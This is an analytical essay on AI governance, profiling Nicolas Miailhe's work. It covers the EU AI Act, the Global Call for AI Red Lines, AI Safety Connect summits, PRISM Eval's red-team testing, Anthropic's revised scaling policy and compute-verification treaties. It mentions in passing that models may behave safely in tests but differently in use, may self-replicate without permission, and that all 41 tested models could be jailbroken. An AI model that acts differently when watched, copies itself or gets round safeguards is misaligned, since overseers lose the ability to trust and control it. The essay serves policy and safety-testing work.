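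Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued against tiers. Google wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, and wrote that the Council, where EU governments negotiate, also favoured regulation by use. It argued that training compute is a poor guide to danger, since two models may take the same computing power to train even if only one developer filters the data and tests for safety. Better algorithms also let small models match older, larger ones, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous systems. Google also objected to compulsory outside testing because qualified testers were scarce and would see competing companies' secrets.

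Some academics shared the first objection. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the general-purpose category inconsistent with a law based on risk.

Google was right that compute is a crude measure, but TFS had also treated it as a stopgap. Both preferred to judge models by what they can do, but they disagreed about whether the rules should be mandatory. Google compared its preferred performance tests to crash tests for cars, which are mandatory for carmakers, yet it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details.

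### What the EU adopted

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two classes of general-purpose model. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, or by other means.

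The Act's approach resembles the TFS blueprint in outline, since the duties apply to the models themselves and become stricter for the most capable. But its threshold is higher than TFS wanted. TFS had asked for stricter binding duties from 10^24 training operations, while the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, according to CFG, a Brussels think tank. By TFS's count, eight of the ten models above its preferred threshold in 2023 fell below the EU's. The difference soon stopped mattering for the leading companies, because GPT-4 was already above the higher threshold.

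The resemblance does not show that TFS caused the result, because the Future of Life Institute (2023), a better-known campaign group, was also asking for duties on general-purpose AI and a central AI Office to coordinate enforcement. Moës is now vice-chair of the Scientific Panel that advises on the Act, which suggests he is well regarded in Brussels but does not establish who shaped the text. Miailhe was still TFS's president during the campaign, but the blueprint does not list him among its team.

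The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in the days before the powers began.

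The first test came at once, over July's break-in at Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his call for the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

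TFS thinks questions are not enough, so in November it joined two other groups in writing to EU leaders to ask for the full range of measures, up to fines and the removal of models from the market. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the letter's main complaint is that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The EU's law has real penalties, but the EU has yet to build much capacity to check whether companies comply.

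### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The AI Act applies only in the EU. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners issued on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

TFS, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised the call for red lines, according to iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*. Niki Iliadis of TFS and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA led the work. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, and there are now more than 300 signatories, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed too.

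Miailhe is among the signatories, listed as TFS's "Founder and Non-Executive Chairman". He also gave the campaign a platform through AI Safety Connect, which held a panel on red lines in New York that same month. Iliadis raised the fear there that such limits would stop innovation. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress.

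The campaign endorses no particular red line, which probably made it easier to sign. Its examples are either bans on certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, or bans on certain behaviors by AI systems, whatever their users ask.

A ban on AI behaviour is useful only if someone can check compliance. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains how to draft one. Experts describe some conduct that is clearly acceptable and some that is clearly not, then work through the cases in between until few remain in doubt. "Power-seeking" is hard to judge because a system that asks for more computing power may need it to do its job. Self-replication, one of the call's examples, is easier because a tester can place a model in a sealed network and see whether it copies itself to another machine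 without permission. But the call's version also covers systems that can "significantly" improve themselves, and experts would need to define "significantly" in the same way.

Passing a test does not prove that a model will never cross the line. The OECD essay acknowledges that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove this, because they do not fully understand how the models work and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It argues that developers should bear the burden of proof anyway, as operators of nuclear plants do. Taken literally, this would keep many current models off the market. Governments that want those models are unlikely to accept it, so a workable agreement would probably have to require strong evidence instead of proof.

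### Will states agree?

In reply to sceptics, the campaign points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. For AI, the campaign suggests national regulators and an international body modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

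These precedents show that rivals can sign agreements, but they are weaker evidence that rivals can verify compliance. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. AI will need its own verification methods, because a company can copy a model in minutes, whereas chemical weapons inspectors could count shells and drums.

Governments should find it easiest to agree on limits that nobody gains by breaking. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents said that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted. No government benefits from software that copies itself beyond its owner's control either. But the campaign's list also includes autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which some governments do want.

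The campaign also cites the treaty banning landmines, which smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. A similar coalition could not stop American or Chinese companies from building a dangerous model, but it could refuse to let them sell it in its members' markets. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI Act already works this way for American companies that want to operate in the EU.

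Governments have mostly discussed red lines rather than acted on them. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in its first six months. One took place in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, during AI Safety Connect's day of meetings beside the India AI summit. AI Safety Connect says the workshop aimed to find where red lines were already forming and where countries' positions overlapped. The speakers included officials from Denmark, Brazil, Japan and Singapore. The campaign says the same six risks came up "independently" at every workshop, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and had already published a list of examples.

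An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, another of the call's examples, was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to 高. The amendments that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

There is still no worldwide agreement, and the deadline is less than a month away. The campaign had hoped for a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers before the end of the year. According to the campaign, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its own push for a global pact in November, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would make one easier to reach. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time.

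## What does he now say about frontier AI risk, and what does he propose?

Miailhe excluded AGI from his analysis in 2017, but by 2026 it was his main subject. He now argues that companies are getting close to systems more capable than people, and that governments can't build institutions to control them fast enough. He wants outsiders to test frontier models and regulators to back up the companies' own safety policies. He also wants a treaty that would let the United States and China check each other's AI computing.

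He works on testing through PRISM Eval, where it is already a business, and on diplomacy through AI Safety Connect. He has described his idea for a treaty in a few sentences, and it depends on technology that nobody has fully built.

### Velocity shock

When Hammond-Errey asked Miailhe in June 2026 for his biggest concerns about AI, he answered "the velocity shock". He meant that companies are moving quickly towards superintelligent AI while the institutions that could put safety first do not exist. He sees nothing for AI comparable to clinical trials in medicine.

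He applies the same idea to work and politics. Machines have always helped some workers and replaced others, he said, but this time the change is coming too fast. If a government tries to protect its authors' copyright, a company may say it will build its data centre in Thailand or Malaysia instead. The government then has little time to gather the public support it would need to refuse.

Miailhe wishes people had sooner discussed "strategic" loss of control, meaning loss of control over how companies develop and deploy AI systems. This is broader than a machine escaping its operators. A society could lose control in this sense even if every system obeyed its owner, because competition would determine how the systems were developed and used.

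He also worries about technical control. He said that developers "breed" their models more than they engineer them, and cannot explain how a model reaches its answers. At AI Safety Connect's New Delhi meeting in February, he said that people were building technology that "could become more intelligent than us and that we don't understand", according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). He strongly supports interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but warns that companies might use the results to make models more capable without making them easier to control.

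His argument is less convincing on why institutions could not catch up, since he himself pointed out that political leaders reacted quickly to Covid and to nuclear dangers.

He also does not say that disaster is certain. He recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. He called this thesis "radical" and, without endorsing it, said the book "deserves a read". In the New Delhi session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), his own aim was "commonsensical AI risk management".

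### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Miailhe told Hammond-Errey that an Anthropic co-founder's talk of a slowdown was partly fundraising, since the company was competing with OpenAI and preparing to go public. But he also thought there was something real behind it, because anyone who used the technology could see how fast it was improving.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, a briefing for Ifri, Pajot (2026) examines the catastrophe stories that spread after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the largest companies began asking for a pause and regulation.

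Miailhe's view is more reasonable. A warning can help a company raise money and still be true, so the motive behind it is little help in judging whether it is true. The Hugging Face break-in, a month after his interview, was better evidence than any executive's forecast because it was an actual event.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have discussed these risks mainly at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each with some progress but calls the results limited and non-binding.

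Miailhe ran meetings alongside the Paris and New Delhi summits. It is unclear whether he attended the first two summits, at Bletchley and Seoul. He told Hammond-Errey that "we" started defining the companies' voluntary commitments at Bletchley, but he may have meant the field as a whole. The companies made their formal Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024.

He considers the great outcome of the Bletchley summit to be the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. But he thinks they are weak, underfunded and short of scientific capacity. In his view, they do not need to become regulators, but they should be a "lighthouse for society" that helps people understand the technology.

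The summits have moved away from safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in New Delhi towards spreading AI and using it for development. Hodes complained there that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles, and said AI Safety Connect's goal was to put it back.

AI Safety Connect aims to meet every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. It has also begun to hold small workshops for people who work at AI companies.

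| Date | Place | Participants | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris, beside the AI Action Summit | Speakers from universities, non-profits and technology companies | First meeting |
| 25 September 2025 | UN, New York | About 100 expected | Panels on red lines, company safety work and safety institutes |
| 13 October 2025 | New York | At most 10 | Trial workshop on coordination between AI companies |
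| 18–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, beside the AI Impact Summit | About 250 on the first day | Nine panels, workshops and demonstrations, then sessions with industry and ministers |
| Undated, probably 2026 | Singapore | 52 | Closed workshop for Chinese and Western AI companies and academics |

In New Delhi, Miailhe said he hoped to hold a fourth edition at the UN General Assembly. It is unclear whether that edition took place in September 2026.

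The meetings attract senior people. Dick Schoof, then prime minister of the Netherlands, spoke in New Delhi, and the head of the OECD, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, and a World Bank vice-president took part in the ministerial session. Sponsors also had prominent roles. Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, gave an opening address, and Eileen Donahoe, founder of Sympatico Ventures, moderated the ministerial session. Her panel included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, another sponsor.

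The United States has been harder to attract. No American official spoke at the September 2025 meeting, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025). Miailhe told Axios that he wanted Washington to be "more publicly supportive".

So far the meetings have produced contacts and ideas but no agreement between governments or companies. The workshops come closest to practical coordination. At its *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), AI Safety Connect asked safety researchers what stops companies from working together and how anyone could verify a red line. Singapore's safety institute co-hosted its Singapore meeting, the *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, with a Beijing institute as a partner. Participants discussed how companies could contact one another in a crisis. The meeting was also meant to prepare a second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international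 list of research priorities for AI safety.

This is useful groundwork, especially if Chinese and American engineers come to know whom to call. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how to respond together when prevention fails. Preparation places a heavy burden on a few organisations and benefits everyone a little, so companies tend to do too little of it. Mengesha proposes a regular meeting place as one remedy.

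Miailhe ended the New Delhi session by calling the coordination gap "real", "urgent" and "closable". Four months later, Hammond-Errey asked whether his belief that it could close had grown weaker or stronger. "Much stronger," he replied, adding that "failure is not an option". But the reasons he gave, how fast AI is advancing and how much is at stake, are reasons to close the gap rather than evidence that it can be closed. He also conceded that coordination was becoming harder as the need for it grew.

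One obstacle he described in more detail is that countries that fear dependence on foreign AI may neglect safety to catch up. He also warned that countries without legitimate access to the technology would steal it or "distill" it, which means training a model on a better model's answers. On this view, middle powers need some control over AI before they will help to restrain it. This is a good argument for including them, though more countries with advanced models would also mean more developers to monitor.

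### Testing as science and as business

Miailhe begins his case for better testing with the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. He ridiculed sending a model 50 prewritten prompts and concluding that it does not behave in a certain way. He said the test "becomes a joke" if the prompts are already public, because the developer may have trained the model on them.

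Suppose, for example, that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 200, at random. The chance that 50 answers in a row are all safe is 0.995^50, or about 0.78, so a 50-prompt test would miss the fault 78 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 600 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A service that used the model to give a million answers a day would produce about 5,000 dangerous ones daily.

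Real faults are rarely spread so evenly. Some appear only in a long conversation, or when a model can use other software, and 600 prompts that don't test those conditions will miss them. Miailhe therefore wants tests that specify the context and cover the whole system, including the tools around the model. He also prefers comparing models to judging one alone.

He admits that nobody has yet worked out the science of measuring these systems. Measurement is also difficult because a model may behave safely during a test and differently in use, as Sharma (2026) notes in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, citing the latest International AI Safety Report.

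PRISM Eval, where Miailhe is chief executive, sells such tests. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Nicolas Miailhe* advertises it as a for-profit evaluations start-up. Its main product, the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET), is a set of tools for probing language models for unwanted behaviour. The French armed forces ministry named PRISM Eval and CEA-List, a public research institute, the two winners of an AI security challenge with more than a dozen entrants, according to ActuIA's *PRISM Eval and CEA-List, Winners of the AI Security Challenge*.

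Miailhe worked with Pierre Peigné-Lefebvre, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Tom David on the company's 2025 robustness ranking. They found that all 41 leading models they tested could be made to give harmful answers, though some were over 300 times harder to break than others.

This gives Miailhe a conflict of interest. He urges governments to require outside testing, he runs meetings where officials discuss it, and his company would gain customers if governments did so. CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that speakers at an AI Safety Connect briefing in New Delhi presented auditing and verification as possible growth industries.

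He does not hide his two roles. Hammond-Errey treated them as a source of insight, and neither she nor he raised the conflict of interest. In his defence, he was calling for binding rules on AI six years before he had tests to sell, and people with no stake in PRISM Eval also want independent evaluation. But even with disclosure, testers have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Regulators could reduce that pressure by accrediting testers and assigning them to companies, and they should not let people who sell tests write the standards alone.

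### Promises under competition

Most frontier AI companies publish a framework describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Miailhe told Hammond-Errey that these frameworks are useful but insufficient. He thinks outside evaluators and regulators should be able to review them but cannot currently do so properly. He now places companies' own policies beneath the soft and hard instruments he called for in 2018, and wants the laws enforced strongly enough to match the companies' power.

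His main example was Anthropic, which he said had gone furthest with these frameworks but had "started to renege" on its responsible scaling policy. He blamed the race with OpenAI to go public.

He is right that Anthropic weakened a central promise. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new version also added regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and some outside review, so Anthropic did not abandon the policy altogether. The link to a stock market listing is Miailhe's inference.

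Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the "race to the bottom" Miailhe described in 2018, with companies in place of states. If the company was sincere, the episode supports his case for binding rules even more than bad faith would, because it means that even companies with good intentions give in to competitive pressure.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a newer test of voluntary promises. Macron hosted the meeting that produced it, and Miailhe signed for AI Safety Connect, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). That version lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

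The text contains much of what Miailhe has asked for. The signatories agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks and build ways to shut down their models.

Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control. Sharma reports from New Delhi that a stop command for AI agents has to reach every model and tool in a workflow, and customers or other companies may run many of those.

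The Paris Call sets no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, AI Safety Connect's partner in several workshops, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. By Miailhe's standard, the Paris Call is another useful but insufficient framework.

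### A treaty to check computation

Miailhe made his most ambitious proposal at the end of the June interview, when he called for a new institution, created by treaty, to carry out "real-time cryptographic verification" of some AI computing in the United States, China and other countries. The verification would cover pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and inference, running a finished one. Countries could then agree not to build something too dangerous and know that the others were complying.

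He gave no design. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one way to check training, and a treaty body could work along similar lines:

1. **Agree on a limit.** States decide which training runs to prohibit, or which need permission, for example above a certain amount of computing.
2. **Count the chips.** Each state declares its advanced chips and data centres, and inspectors compare the declarations with sales and manufacturing records.
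3. **Record the work.** During training, chips regularly save a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if someone altered it.
4. **Check samples.** The developer later supplies a record of the training run. Inspectors repeat small parts of it in a secure facility and see whether the results match the fingerprints.
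5. **Look for gaps.** Inspectors compare the work that developers report with the work the declared chips could have done. A large difference may point to a hidden project.

For inference, inspectors could regenerate a sample of a service's answers to check whether they came from the model the developer declared. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic make an exact match difficult, so inspectors would need to agree on how much difference to allow.

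Miailhe called his plan "totally possible", but Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identify six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. Together these could eventually give states confidence that others are complying, because a cheating state would have to defeat several at once. But much of the technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to break it, so real-time checking between rivals is a research goal for now. States could start sooner with declarations, inspections and whistleblowers, which need less new technology.

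Two technical problems would remain even with good equipment. China increasingly makes its own AI chips, and neither country would readily trust security features designed by the other. A fixed limit on computing would miss a growing number of dangerous projects as algorithms improve. Google made this objection to thresholds in the AI Act.

The political obstacles are at least as large. Miailhe saw an opening in June because Presidents Xi and Trump were exploring cooperation on the AI race's risks to the financial system. But in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios. Brookings sees American support for the New Delhi summit's declaration as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal institutions, and a treaty body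 would be a formal institution.

An agreement between only the United States and China might avoid the American objection to international control, as bilateral arms treaties did during the Cold War. But it would give the middle powers Miailhe speaks for no say, and they would have to rely on the two rivals to inspect each other.
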